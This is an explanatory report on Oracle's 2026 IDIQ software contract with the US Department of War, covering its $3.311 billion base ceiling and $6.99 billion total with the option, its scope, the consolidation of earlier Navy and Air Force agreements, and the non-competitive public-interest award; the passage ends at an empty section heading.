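# Oracle's 2026 Pentagon software contract: up to $7 billion over ten years

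## What was awarded in July 2026 and how to read the figures

On 23 July 2026 the US Department of War gave the software company Oracle a contract through which the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard can buy Oracle software and services. The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, has used the name Department of War since September 2025. The contract allows up to $3.311 billion of purchases over five years. The government may extend it for another five years, which would raise the total limit to $6.99 billion. The department committed no money when it made the award. Each office commits money only when it places an order.

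The contract is an enterprise software agreement, which sets the terms and prices for a whole organisation to buy a supplier's software. It is part of the Enterprise Software Initiative (ESI), the Pentagon programme that negotiates such agreements for use across the department. The Department of the Navy negotiated this one for the whole Pentagon.

The $7 billion figure in most headlines is real, but it is a poor guide to what the government has promised to buy. To see why, it helps to know a little about what Oracle sells and how this type of contract works.

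### What the military buys from Oracle

Oracle's core product is a database, software that stores records and lets many people and programs search and change them at once. The company also sells add-ons for encrypting, auditing and tuning the database. Its other products include middleware, which passes requests between a database and the applications people use, and business applications for accounting, personnel and supply. DLT, a reseller that Oracle authorises to sell its software to the government, lists all of these for Navy buyers in its *Oracle III Enterprise Software License Agreement Overview* (2026). The list also includes the Java programming platform and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, which is computing power that customers rent in Oracle's data centres.

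Several large military systems run on these products. The Marine Corps uses the Global Combat Support System – Marine Corps to track supplies and maintenance. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described the system in *Global Combat Support System* as a commercial package built on Oracle's E-Business Suite. In a recent request for information, Marine Corps Systems Command reported more than 25,000 users and asked companies about both supporting the system and shutting it down. Defence agencies use the Defense Agencies Initiative for budgeting and accounting. That system was moving to a newer release of the same Oracle suite when DOT&E reported on tests held in 2015.

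The Army's newer example is its Integrated Personnel and Pay System, which holds personnel records for active soldiers, reservists and the National Guard, and whose payroll part the Army is still developing, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Personnel and Pay System*. Oracle calls the system the largest implementation of its PeopleSoft software in history and says the Army plans to move it to Oracle's cloud.

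The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Oracle Enterprise Software License Agreement II Awarded*, which describes an agreement that began in February 2022, reports that Oracle technology serves more than 300 mission-critical systems and that the Air Force owns over a million Oracle licences. So a good part of the new contract will cover the upkeep of existing systems.

### Licences and support

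On-premises software runs on the customer's own servers rather than in a supplier's cloud, and the customer needs a licence to run it. The Department of the Navy's *Ordering Guide for Oracle III Enterprise Software Licensing (ESL) Agreement* (2023) defines a licence as the legal right to install, use or otherwise interact with a program, on terms the supplier sets. Oracle sells some licences by the processor and others by the user.

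A customer buys a perpetual licence once and keeps it indefinitely, while a subscription lapses when payment stops. The difference matters less to a budget than one might expect, because a perpetual licence still brings a yearly bill for support for as long as the software stays in use. Support, which official documents also call maintenance, covers updates, security fixes and help. Navy policy requires offices to buy it with every new licence and to keep it current on the licences they already own, since unpatched software is a security risk. The Navy's guide records central funding of support for 1,240,664 database licences that the service acquired under earlier agreements.

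Some customers avoid counting copies by signing an unlimited licence agreement, which lets them use named products without limit for a fixed term and fee. The Navy's agreement covers 11 products and the Air Force's covers 15. For products without unlimited use, the Navy's guide has a catalogue of discounts from Oracle's published prices.

With software as a service, the supplier runs the application on its own machines and the customer pays to use it over a network, whereas on-premises software runs on the customer's machines. The distinction matters here because accounts of the contract disagree about what it covers.

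### Reading the notice

The Pentagon publishes a daily list of its larger contracts. Oracle's is the first Navy entry in the Department of War's *Contracts for July 23, 2026* (2026) and is one paragraph long.

The announcement describes the contract as "single-award", which means that only Oracle America, Inc. can receive orders under it. The Secretary of the Navy authorised the award without competition, on public-interest grounds. The contract is also "firm-fixed-price", which means that the buyer and Oracle settle the price of each order in advance and Oracle absorbs any cost above it. The contract as a whole does not have one price, because buyers define prices, deliverables and performance criteria order by order, according to Oracle's press release of the same day (Oracle, 2026).

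The contract is an "indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity" (IDIQ) contract, which fixes the terms and a maximum value, with purchases made later through separate orders. *16.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for buying, allows an agency to use this type when it cannot predict how much it will need and does not want to commit itself beyond a minimum. Oracle must fill the orders it receives, up to the maximum, but the government does not have to keep ordering until it reaches that amount.

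That maximum, called the ceiling, is $3,311,000,000 for a five-year ordering period. It does not commit the government to spending that much. Under the same regulation, contracting officers are to base the ceiling on market research, the trend of recent contracts, a survey of likely users or some other rational basis. So $3.311 billion can fairly be read as an official view of how large demand could become, but not as a forecast of sales.

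The notice also mentions an "unexercised option", which gives the government the right, but not the duty, to extend the contract on set terms. Using it would raise the contract's cumulative value to $6,990,000,000. With five initial years and a five-year option, Oracle's contract has the longest term the Pentagon can normally give. *217.204 Contracts*, a clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the general rulebook, limits the ordering period of a contract like this to five years at first and ten years in total with options. The total can exceed ten years only if the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.

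Perhaps the most important sentence in the paragraph is "No funds will be obligated at time of award." GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines an obligation in its budget glossary as a definite commitment that creates a legal liability for the government to pay, and gives placing an order as one example. Under the Oracle contract, obligations arise with each task order, a single purchase by one office with its own scope, price and funding. *Subpart 16.5* of the general rulebook uses "task order" for services and "delivery order" for supplies. The Pentagon's notice uses "task order" for everything, but this doesn't affect the figures.

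Federal contracting rules require an IDIQ contract to state a minimum that the government must buy, and the minimum has to be more than a token amount. The Oracle contract may well contain one, but the notice does not give its size or explain how the Navy will meet it. The reported obligation on 23 July was zero. The same day's list of contracts suggests how small these minimums can be. Three companies that will repair aircraft engines for the Air Force share a ceiling of about $343 million, and the Air Force obligated $1,500 at award, or $500 for each company.

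The whole department, the intelligence community and the Coast Guard may order under the contract. Oracle says that contractors authorised by the department may also buy through it. The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific in San Diego is in charge of the contract, whose number is N66001-26-D-0020. Anyone who wants to know how much the government actually spends will need that number to find the orders, because the ceiling is only the most it could spend.

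### The arithmetic

The $6.99 billion total includes the first $3.311 billion, and the option accounts for the remaining $3.679 billion.

| | First five years | Option period | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $3.311 billion | $3.679 billion | $6.990 billion |
| Average per year | $662 million | $736 million | $699 million |

The yearly average is about 11% higher in the second period than in the first, which is what steady growth of roughly 2.1% a year would produce. The Pentagon's notice gives no reason for the increase, which could reflect expected price rises, more users or a margin.

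These are averages, not yearly allowances. The general contracting rules let an agency cap orders within a given period, but the notice includes no such cap, so orders could be larger in some years than in others.

The Air Force's 2022 agreement with Oracle was worth $420 million over five years, or $84 million a year, which is about an eighth of the new contract's yearly average in its first period. The comparison is rough because the Air Force is only one of many buyers and the two agreements do not cover exactly the same things.

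### Why "$7 billion over ten years" overstates the deal

The headline of Collins (2026), *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War*, gave the simplest version of the story. Others were more careful about the term; Mike Stone of Reuters, for example, called it an "up-to-10-year" agreement. The Pentagon did much to spread the $7 billion figure by putting it in the title of its release, *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (Department of War, 2026), although the text correctly gives the five-year base and the five-year option.

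Oracle may receive orders of up to $3.311 billion over the first five years, and up to $6.99 billion over ten if the government takes up its option to extend the contract. The second period accounts for about 53% of the ten-year total. Even in the first five years, Oracle receives the full $3.311 billion only if offices order that much. The headline figure of $7 billion over ten years leaves out both conditions.

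The $7 billion is not new business for Oracle. The agreement combines existing contracts and provides no new funding, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards Oracle $7B agreement for consolidated software tools, licenses*. Breaking Defense's *Oracle inks $7 billion deal to consolidate Pentagon software purchases* (2026) reports that defence organisations had bought Oracle software separately for years. The Navy and Air Force agreements are two examples. Much of the money spent through the new contract would have gone to Oracle anyway, and the department justifies the deal by saying it will spend at least $441 million less.

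However, "no new funding" describes only the award itself. Offices can use the contract to buy new licences, subscriptions and consulting as well as to renew old support, so the department's total spending on Oracle could rise or fall over the next ten years. Neither the notice nor the release gives how much the department now spends on Oracle each year, so an outsider cannot tell whether an average of $662 million a year leaves much room for growth.

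### What the contract covers

The Department of War's official notice, its release and Oracle's own publications describe the contract's scope differently. The notice lists perpetual and subscription licences, maintenance and support renewals, software as a service, "customer success services" and consulting. The release describes a contract for "the Department's on-premises Oracle usage" and mentions no other kind of product.

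Oracle's press release closely matches the notice, listing on-premises software and support, software as a service, and professional services. Oracle's web page for customers of the contract adds "cloud services" and "engineered systems". "Engineered systems" is Oracle's name for machines it sells with hardware and software already fitted together.

| | Award notice | Pentagon release | Oracle press release | Oracle contract page |
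|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | Yes, perpetual and subscription | Yes, on-premises | Yes, on-premises | Yes |
| Support | Yes | No mention | Yes | No separate mention |
| Software as a service | Yes | No mention | Yes | Probably, under "cloud services" |
| Consulting or professional services | Yes | No mention | Yes | Yes |
| Other cloud services | No mention | No mention | Not in the list of offerings | Possibly, under "cloud services" |
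| Engineered systems | No mention | No mention | No mention | Yes |

The official notice settles part of this disagreement. It includes software as a service, as does Oracle's press release, so the contract is not confined to on-premises software. The Pentagon's release is best read as describing the deal's main purpose, which fits the statement by the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who spoke only of on-premises products. Where the two official texts differ, the notice deserves more weight because it was written to record the terms of the award, and the release to promote it.

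Whether the contract covers hardware is harder to establish. Before the award, NIWC Pacific's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source Department of Defense Enterprise Software Initiative* announced a plan to buy from Oracle alone. It has the same contract number, an estimated value of $7.13 billion (about 2% above the final ceiling), and a scope that includes hardware. So the Navy at one stage intended to include hardware, and Oracle's page suggests that at least some of it remained in the final contract. The July award notice is a one-paragraph summary and could have omitted it for brevity. It is also possible that the Navy narrowed the scope before the award and that Oracle's page overstates what the contract covers. The first explanation looks more likely because Oracle published its page for the people who will place orders, but the public texts do not prove it.

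"Cloud services" is the vaguest entry. It could mean only software as a service, which the notice includes, or it could also cover Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the rented computing power available through the Navy's existing catalogue. An Oracle sales executive spoke in the press release of a path to "cloud and AI technology", but that is weak evidence of what the contract contains, and no AI product appears in any of the lists.

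Oracle's wording suggests that the agreement's catalogue would decide both questions. Its contract page limits the offer to products and services "as outlined in the agreement catalog", and both there and in a one-page summary Oracle (2026) refers to "certain" commercial products, not everything it sells. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, advises in its *Contracting Cone* that an agency should confirm that an order fits the contract's scope, ordering period and ceiling before placing it. An office that wants an Oracle machine or space in Oracle's cloud should therefore check the catalogue for the item rather than rely on either side's announcement.

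## Why the Pentagon moved its Oracle purchases into one contract

The Pentagon can broadly buy a supplier's software in three ways. Each office can sign its own contract, each military service can sign one for all its offices, or the whole department can share one. Since 2013, the Pentagon has moved its Oracle purchases from separate office contracts to a single department-wide contract, and the Navy and the Air Force did much of the early work.

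### The Navy and Air Force agreements

On 13 June 2013 the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, gave the reseller DLT a five-year agreement for Oracle software. Until then its offices had paid for Oracle support under more than 350 separate agreements. According to the Department of the Navy's *Oracle Software Enterprise License Agreement Signed* (2013), these would move into the new agreement as each came up for renewal. All Navy organisations had to use the new agreement, which gave them unlimited use of seven products (the main database, five add-ons and the WebLogic middleware) and froze support payments through fiscal year 2018.

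In 2013, the Navy expected central authorisation, ordering and payment to help it see how much Oracle software it used, forecast costs and avoid buying too much. The Pentagon gave similar reasons in July 2026, when it promised a clearer view of use and spending across the department.

The Navy's current agreement, Oracle III, began on 31 May 2023. Its name and the five-year term of the first agreement suggest that a second one covered 2018 to 2023. The list of unlimited products has grown from seven to 11 since 2013, and all four additions are security tools.

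The Air Force also had an earlier Oracle agreement before its 2022 one. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, the 2022 agreement consolidates more than 600 Oracle contracts and the previous one also covered more than 600, so the Air Force had probably done most of the combining before 2022. It made smaller additions that year, bringing in a separate deal for unlimited Java subscriptions and securing 15 Oracle engineers to work directly on its systems. With unlimited use, it also avoids "true-up" bills, the extra charges a customer faces after installing more copies than it bought.

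### The offices these agreements left out

Each agreement served one military department, and even there some offices had to buy elsewhere. The Department of the Navy bars four groups from its current agreement:

- its medical bureau
- the headquarters of the joint commands it supports, including Pacific Command and US Forces Japan
- programmes it runs on behalf of the whole Pentagon, such as the one for non-lethal weapons
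- bodies under its office for special access programmes, which are among the most secret

The guide does not explain the exclusions, but the reason may be that the licence is unlimited. When a customer can install as many copies as it likes, the main limit on what the supplier gives away is who counts as the customer. The supplier therefore has good reason to define the customer narrowly, and the buyer has to pay or bargain for each group it adds. The Air Force's first agreement also had "excluded entities", but its 2022 agreement covered them for new licences and support.

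Neither agreement covered the Army or the defence agencies, so any arrangements they had with Oracle were separate. Some of the largest Oracle systems belong to them, including the Army's personnel system and the agencies' shared accounting system. The July 2026 contract is the first of these agreements to cover every group.

| Agreement | Term | Who may buy |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, 2013 | Five years from June 2013 | Department of the Navy |
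| Air Force, 2022 | 28 February 2022 to 27 February 2027, with options | Department of the Air Force, including some bodies it had previously excluded |
| Navy, 2023 | 31 May 2023 to 30 May 2028 | Department of the Navy, apart from the excluded groups |
| Whole Pentagon, 2026 | Five years from July 2026, plus a five-year option | The whole department, the intelligence community and the Coast Guard |

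### The 2025 memo

Political pressure for cheaper software rose in 2025. On 10 April, in *Continuing Elimination of Wasteful Spending at the DoD*, Hegseth (2025) told the department's chief information officer to check by 18 April that the department paid only for licences it used and features it needed. The officer also had 30 days to plan how to negotiate software and cloud prices as good as those of any other American enterprise.

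DefenseScoop presents the Oracle contract as the latest result of this drive. The link is plausible but loose, because Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, mentioned neither Oracle nor enterprise agreements in the memo, and most of the savings he announced came from ending consulting contracts. Still, the licence audit suggests a reason to combine contracts. A department can't tell whether it pays for unused licences until it knows which licences it owns, and that is hard to find out when hundreds of offices hold their own contracts.

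The Pentagon already had a process for making department-wide software deals. The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent (DoD EA) for Commercial Software Product Management*, a directive that the deputy secretary signed in September 2018, made the Secretary of the Navy the buyer of certain software for the whole department. It covers "core enterprise technology agreements", which are department-wide deals for products that the Pentagon spends heavily on or that fit its plans. The Navy studies the market, runs the purchase and measures how each agreement performs. The other services and agencies send the Navy their requirements and pay for their own share.

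This is why a Navy office in San Diego signed a contract that the Army will use. The directive also covers the joint commands, which send their software needs to the service that supports them. As a result, the Pacific headquarters that the Navy had to exclude from its own agreement can get software through the joint one.

### When an office has to use the contract

The Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules (subpart 208.74) requires offices to buy commercial software through the Enterprise Software Initiative's procedures. The steps appear in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 8* (2026).

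An office first checks the programme's website for licences or support the Pentagon already holds, and must use them if they meet the need. If there are none, it looks for an enterprise agreement that covers the product, then reviews the terms and prices. It must buy through the agreement if that is the best value.

If the agreement is not the best value, the office has to raise its concerns with the official who manages the agreement. That official has three working days to improve the offer, give a date for improving it, or decline. The office may buy by other means if the official declines, does not reply in time, or has no plan to change the agreement within 90 days. A senior official in the office's own service or agency can also grant a waiver once the three days have passed.

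The 2018 directive is stricter, making core enterprise technology agreements "mandatory for use" whenever a purchase falls within their scope. The July award notice cites that directive as a basis for the Oracle contract, so the contract very probably counts as one of these agreements. A newer instruction, the Department of War's *Information Technology Category Management* (2026), is less strict. It requires offices to use shared arrangements first "unless mission or cost dictate otherwise", and to use core agreements in line with Subpart 208.74, which contains the steps for buying elsewhere. This most naturally means that an office must start with the Oracle contract but can leave it if it finds a better deal and the manager will not match it.

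That exit may matter less for Oracle than for other suppliers. Oracle owns the software and authorises its resellers, so an office looking for a cheaper source of the same product may find only another price that Oracle has influenced. The exit is more useful to an office that could use a different product. Subpart 208.74 protects that choice by stating that the programme "does not dictate the products or services to be acquired".

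The duty is also weaker for buyers outside the Pentagon, because the 2018 directive binds only the Pentagon's own organisations and exempts enterprise agreements funded by the National Intelligence Program. Intelligence agencies with that funding and the Coast Guard, which normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, may order from the Oracle contract, but the directive does not require them to.

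### Which rules survived the rewrite

The government began rewriting its purchasing rules in 2025, after a presidential order to remove anything not required by law or sound purchasing. Some of the older texts no longer apply, but the rewrite kept the main rules behind the Oracle contract.

The revised Subpart 208.74 has been in force since 16 March 2026. The detailed steps hardly changed from the older *PGI 208.74*; the new version mostly replaces "shall" with "must". The 2018 directive is also still in effect, since both the Oracle award notice and the new instruction rely on it.

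Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, approved that instruction on 23 July 2026, the day of the Oracle award, to replace a July 2000 memo on buying commercial software. It took effect six days later, so it did not govern the award, but it does govern how offices use the contract. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the instruction makes a board under one of Davies's deputies responsible for the strategy and gives the daily work to a group with members from every part of the department.

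The instruction contains an outdated reference. It cites Part 51 of the general rulebook as the procedure for contracting officers to follow when they let contractors buy through enterprise agreements, but the March revision had already moved the contents of Part 51 to Part 8. Contractors can still get permission to use the agreements.

The revised subpart is also temporary. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a two-phase process in which the department first issues interim texts, then turns them into permanent rules after public comment. The March text lasts until the department withdraws it or completes the second phase. The Oracle contract could run until 2036, so its later orders may well fall under different rules.

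### The Microsoft agreement

The closest comparison is a deal for Microsoft software that the Pentagon announced on 28 May 2026, two months before the Oracle award, according to the Department of War's *In the News* page. Dell Federal Systems, a reseller, holds the five-year, $9.69 billion blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement that lets offices place orders on terms the government has already negotiated.

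Officials explained their reasons for the Microsoft contract more fully than they did for Oracle's. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*, Davies and Barry Tanner, the acting chief information officer of the Navy, complained of "license sprawl". Some people had picked up several active licences for the same software as they moved between posts. Davies's office could not look up what the department owned, so it had to ask each organisation which agreements it had and how much it was spending. Davies also connected the problem to the department's efforts to pass a financial audit.

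Tanner argued mainly that one contract would save time. He expected a single, fully staffed ordering office to handle orders in weeks instead of months. He also said the department had drawn on the Navy's own consolidation work, which began in 2021.

These reasons apply only partly to Oracle. Microsoft 365 licences belong to individual people, who change jobs and leave duplicates behind. Much of Oracle's database software runs on servers, and the Navy's unlimited products are licensed by the processor. Duplicates can still build up when an office retires a system or moves it to new machines, but finding them means checking servers, which is harder than checking a list of staff. The argument about scattered records applies equally to Microsoft and Oracle.

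The Microsoft deal also had a forerunner, a Dell agreement for defence agencies and the Coast Guard worth an estimated $2.49 billion, according to Shephard Media's *Dell picks up major DoD enterprise software deal*. The same Navy office in San Diego awarded it. The 2026 Microsoft agreement is nearly four times as large, and Davies described it as a way to bring the separate agreements into one place. With Oracle, the Pentagon moved from agreements for single services to one for everybody.

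### One contract or local choice

The best argument for a single Oracle contract is that the department will know more about what it buys. If every order carries the same contract number and uses the same catalogue, officials can compare what offices pay and spot software that nobody needs. *What Large Enterprises Can Learn* (2026), an article about the deal by the research and advisory firm Forrester, similarly argues that the greatest financial value often comes from knowing what an organisation owns and uses rather than from discounts.

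A larger customer can usually ask for better terms, but its threat to leave has to be believable, and combining the Pentagon's purchases does not create a second supplier of Oracle databases. The Navy and the Air Force had also been buying in bulk for years. Prices should therefore fall most for the small offices and agencies that had no large agreement, since the department now wants equal prices for all its buyers.

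A single contract also saves work because officials negotiate the terms only once. The Pentagon and Oracle both stress that it will make purchasing faster, but both have an interest in presenting the deal well. The time orders take once offices start using the contract will be better evidence than either party's statements.

One argument for letting offices choose their own software is that they know their own systems best. Forrester warns that a central agreement can push business units towards technology that does not suit them, and that large deals deepen dependence on one supplier. It recommends performance measures and regular reviews of value. Forrester sells advice on negotiating with Oracle, and its article offers general reasoning without evidence from this contract. But its warnings apply to the Pentagon, because hundreds of military systems already rely on Oracle.

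The rules let offices choose another product, but they may still choose Oracle because it is easier to buy. A manager with a tight deadline can order Oracle software from an existing contract, while buying a rival product may require a new competition. Unlimited licences add to this incentive because an extra copy costs the office nothing. Each new system built on Oracle also makes the next negotiation harder for the government.

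The Navy's agreement has some protection against this. Before an office buys a new product from the catalogue, it must research other software that could do the job, and a low price alone does not justify choosing Oracle. An office that wants another copy of an unlimited product needs approval from its programme manager and a senior information officer. Similar checks would be useful under the joint contract, which has far more buyers.

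Under the joint contract, each office still decides what to order and pays from its own budget. The Navy went further in 2013, when it centralised payment as well. The Pentagon's looser arrangement makes headquarters less likely to force unsuitable software on an office. But headquarters may also find waste and be unable to remove it on its own, because the offices control their own budgets.

On balance, a single contract makes the most sense for software the Pentagon already runs. That software needs support either way, and nobody gains from negotiating the same renewal hundreds of times. The case is weaker for new systems, where an office can still choose its supplier and a ready-made Oracle contract could discourage it from considering others.

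### What happens to the older agreements

The July contract overlaps with the Air Force and Navy agreements. The Air Force agreement ends on 27 February 2027, about seven months after the July award, and the Navy agreement ends on 30 May 2028, about 22 months after it.

The Microsoft deal is a good guide to what may come next. Davies expects smaller, older Microsoft contracts to move into the new agreement as they expire. The Air Force has already moved a large one. It renewed its own Microsoft licence agreement through a $1.44 billion order under a Dell blanket purchase agreement with the San Diego office, according to a June contract notice from the Department of War (2026). The order lasts until April 2029. The Air Force centre that placed it, at Maxwell Air Force Base's Gunter Annex in Alabama, also manages the service's Oracle agreement.

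The Air Force may well do the same with Oracle early in 2027 and replace its agreement with one large task order. It would then keep its own deal inside the joint contract, with central terms but a separate budget and product list.

Unlimited use could complicate the move to a joint contract. The Navy and the Air Force can each install certain products without counting copies while their current agreements last, but the July award notice does not mention unlimited use. If the joint contract or its orders provide nothing similar, each service will have to count what it has installed when its agreement ends and pay for further copies. The Navy's unlimited products come with perpetual licences, so it should be able to keep using the copies it already has. Both services need to settle whether unlimited use will continue before they let their agreements lapse.

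Navy offices also face two purchasing rules. A February 2012 memo, cited on the Department of the Navy's *Enterprise Licensing Agreements* page, requires them to use the Navy's own agreements wherever those offer the product. DLT still describes the Oracle agreement as mandatory in its 2026 overview. The 2018 directive also makes the Pentagon's core agreements mandatory, so until May 2028 a Navy office may have two mandatory sources for the same software.

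The conflict should be manageable. An office has little reason to look elsewhere for the 11 unlimited products, because the Navy already pays for them centrally. For other products, it can compare the two catalogues, and the Navy's prices are fixed until May 2028. If the joint contract is cheaper, the office can ask the Navy's or the Marine Corps's deputy chief information officer for a waiver. The Navy is also responsible for both agreements, so it could tell its offices which to use. The groups it excluded from its own agreement can use the joint contract immediately.

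The overlap will affect the early spending figures because two of the largest groups of Oracle users can keep buying through their own agreements for part of the joint contract's first two years. Low spending under the joint contract in that period would be weak evidence that offices are avoiding it, and a sharp rise after February 2027 could mean only that the Air Force has moved its existing purchases to it.

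## How the contract was awarded without competition

The Navy chose Oracle for the joint contract without holding a competition, which federal law allows only on certain grounds. When the Navy announced the purchase in December 2025, it described Oracle as the only company that could meet the need. It made the award in July 2026 on a different ground, after the Secretary of the Navy authorised it as serving the public interest. The two grounds require different decision-makers and different paperwork, so the change affects how much outsiders can learn about the deal.

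### The duty to compete

Military buyers normally have to obtain "full and open competition", which means letting every supplier with the means and the record to do the work make an offer. Title 10 of the US Code, the body of law on the armed forces, imposes this duty, and Part 6 of the general purchasing rulebook puts it into practice. The current version, *FAR Overhaul*, tells officials to use sealed bids when they can choose mainly on price and don't need to discuss the offers. Otherwise, they can ask for competitive proposals.

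Section 3204 of Title 10 has seven exceptions. PolicyRisk's *§3204 Use of Procedures Other Than Competitive Procedures* reproduces the current text. An agency may skip full competition when:

- only one responsible source, or a limited number, can supply what it needs and nothing else will do
- the need is so urgent that the country would suffer serious injury if the agency could not limit the number of bidders
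- it has to keep a particular supplier or research centre available, or hire an expert for a legal dispute
- a treaty, or a foreign government that is paying for the purchase, in effect rules out competition
- another law authorises or requires a particular source, or the agency wants a branded product to resell
- revealing the need to every supplier would compromise national security
- the head of the agency determines that skipping competition is necessary in the public interest

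An agency cannot use any of these to make up for poor planning or because it is worried about its funding.

### The December 2025 notice

NIWC Pacific published its notice of intent, which included the $7.13 billion estimate and the hardware, on 5 December 2025. Its legal ground was that there was only one responsible source. Responses were due by 25 December.

The notice cites "3204(c)(1)", although the one-source exception is now in subsection (a)(1). Congress moved the exceptions when it reorganised the law, and the notice combines the new section number with the old letter. The mistake doesn't change the meaning, because the notice also states the ground in words. The mistake is also common, and the Department of War's list for 23 July 2026 has the same citation in an award of about $15.7 million to an electronics company.

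A notice like this does not invite bids, but it gives other companies a chance to tell the Navy that they could do the work. On the one-source ground, the agency has to consider any offers or statements of capability that it receives. The contracting officer must also write a justification that covers, among other things:

- what the agency needs and why the exception applies
- why the expected cost is fair and reasonable
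- what market research the agency did, or why it did none
- which suppliers expressed interest in writing
- what the agency might do to allow competition next time

At about $7 billion, the contract is large enough that the agency's senior procurement executive, its top purchasing official, has to approve the justification. Congress raised the threshold for this approval from $75 million to $500 million in 2025. An older official copy of the law, govinfo's *§ 3204. Use of procedures other than competitive procedures*, still has the lower figure, and the general rulebook uses $150 million for the Pentagon.

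The agency must remove the supplier's confidential data from the justification, publish it within 14 days of the award, and keep it online for at least 30 days. The agency can withhold the document if publication would create a security risk.

The Pentagon's supplement adds further checks. The text issued in December 2025, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6*, requires a contracting officer who uses the one-source ground to first publish a request for information or a notice seeking other suppliers. The results go into the justification, though a senior official can waive the publication step.

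If the agency bought the same thing without competition before, the officer must also attach the previous justification. The approving official can then check whether the agency took the steps it had promised to encourage competition. This check is useful for software like Oracle's, which the government buys repeatedly. The Department of War revised the supplement on 23 January 2026, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, so some details may have changed by the time of the award.

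### The public-interest decision

The July award relied instead on the public-interest exception, which requires the head of the agency to determine in writing that skipping competition for the purchase is necessary in the public interest. The agency head cannot delegate this decision or apply it to a whole class of purchases. The agency does not have to show that only one company can do the work.

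The agency head must also notify Congress in writing at least 30 days before the award. For an award on 23 July, the deadline was 23 June. Congress does not have to approve the decision, but the notice gives members time to ask questions or object before the agency signs.

For a defence agency to use this exception, the Secretary of Defense has to make the determination. The Navy awarded the Oracle contract, so the Secretary of the Navy decided, even though the defence agencies will also order under it.

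| | Only one responsible source | Public interest |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency must establish | One supplier, or a limited number, can meet the need and no substitute will do | Skipping competition is necessary in the public interest |
| Who approves a contract this large | Senior procurement executive | Head of the agency, in person |
| What the agency must write | A justification, including market research and a finding on cost | A written determination |
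| What Congress must receive | No advance notice under this exception | Written notice at least 30 days before the award |
| What the agency must publish | The justification, normally within 14 days of the award | No justification |

The last row matters most to outsiders judging the deal. The law exempts public-interest awards from the justification, and the duty to publish applies only to that document. Under this exception, the Navy therefore does not have to publish its market research, the names of interested suppliers or its reasons for considering the price fair. It may well have done this work for its own files, but the only reason given in the award notice is "Acting in the public interest".

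A journalist or researcher could use the Freedom of Information Act to request the secretary's determination, although the Navy could remove confidential business information from it. Members of Congress are better placed to ask, since they should have received notice of the decision a month before the award.

### Why the Navy may have changed its ground

Neither the December notice nor the July one explains the change. The most plausible explanation is that the public-interest exception avoids a possible objection from resellers. Oracle is the only maker of its software, but authorised resellers such as DLT also supply Oracle licences and support. Because the one-source exception depends on who can supply a product, a reseller could have argued that the Navy had more than one source.

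Although the one-source justification was open to challenge, the Navy could reasonably have defended it. A reseller can sell Oracle's licences, but it cannot change their terms for the whole Pentagon unless Oracle agrees. If the Navy wanted to negotiate those terms directly, it could only do so with Oracle.

The case for skipping competition was probably weakest for consulting. Other companies can install, adapt and maintain systems that run on Oracle software. The Marine Corps, for example, recently asked companies about supporting its Oracle-based logistics system. The exception lets an agency continue "highly specialized services" with the same supplier, but only if the agency shows that a change would duplicate costs it could not recover through competition or cause unacceptable delays. That would be hard to show in advance for every consulting job over ten years.

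The absence of hardware from the contract is a less likely explanation, because many companies sell servers and removing them would have made the one-source ground easier to defend. The small drop in value from the December estimate is also weak evidence, since it could have come from a change in scope, the negotiations or a revised forecast.

The government's rewrite of its purchasing rules did not force the change either. It kept both exceptions, although their numbers changed between the notice and the award.

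The Pentagon may also have wanted to save time, though the evidence for this is mixed. The public-interest ground involves less paperwork, but it requires the secretary's personal decision and a 30-day wait.

The change does not prove that a competitor objected or that another company could have replaced Oracle. An agency may choose the public-interest exception even when another exception would also fit. The secretary's decision is also not a finding that only Oracle could do the work, because the public-interest exception does not require one.

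### The rule on large contracts with one supplier

Awarding an IDIQ contract without competition is a separate decision from awarding it to a single supplier. An agency can hold an open competition and choose one winner, as the Pentagon planned to do with its JEDI cloud contract. It can also choose several winners and have them compete for each order. The law sets a preference for several winners where practicable, and since 2008 it has restricted large contracts with only one winner.

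The restriction is in section 3403 of Title 10, which appears in govinfo's *Task and Delivery Order Contracts (Multiple Award Contracts)*. It applies to contracts with an estimated value above $100 million, including options. The head of the agency must normally determine in writing that at least one of these grounds applies:

- the expected orders are so closely connected that only one supplier can do the work efficiently
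- the contract allows only fixed-price orders, and it already sets the prices of the products or of the specific tasks
- only one supplier is qualified and able to do the work at a reasonable price
- exceptional circumstances make a single supplier necessary in the public interest

In 2019, Congress stopped requiring a separate determination to use a single supplier when the head of the agency has already determined in writing that one of the seven exceptions to competition applies. The Navy secretary's public-interest decision appears to meet that condition.

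The Pentagon's own rule, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16*, in force since 16 March 2026, is worded slightly differently. It waives the extra determination when the agency has completed a "justification". A public-interest award does not need a justification, so read literally, the waiver would not cover Oracle's contract. This is unlikely to matter, because the statute takes precedence over the regulation. The senior procurement executive could also have made the extra determination, most simply by finding that only Oracle was qualified.

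Under Part 6, offices do not have to hold a new competition for orders under a contract that the agency properly awarded without one. The secretary's single decision to skip competition can therefore cover every order up to the contract's ceiling.

If the contract had been awarded on the ground that only one supplier could meet the need, the written justification would also have had to cover whatever an office ordered. Without a justification, the main limit on orders is the contract's scope. Offices can order anything within that scope without asking other suppliers for offers, so the uncertainty about whether it includes hardware and cloud services matters more.

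### Oracle's case against JEDI

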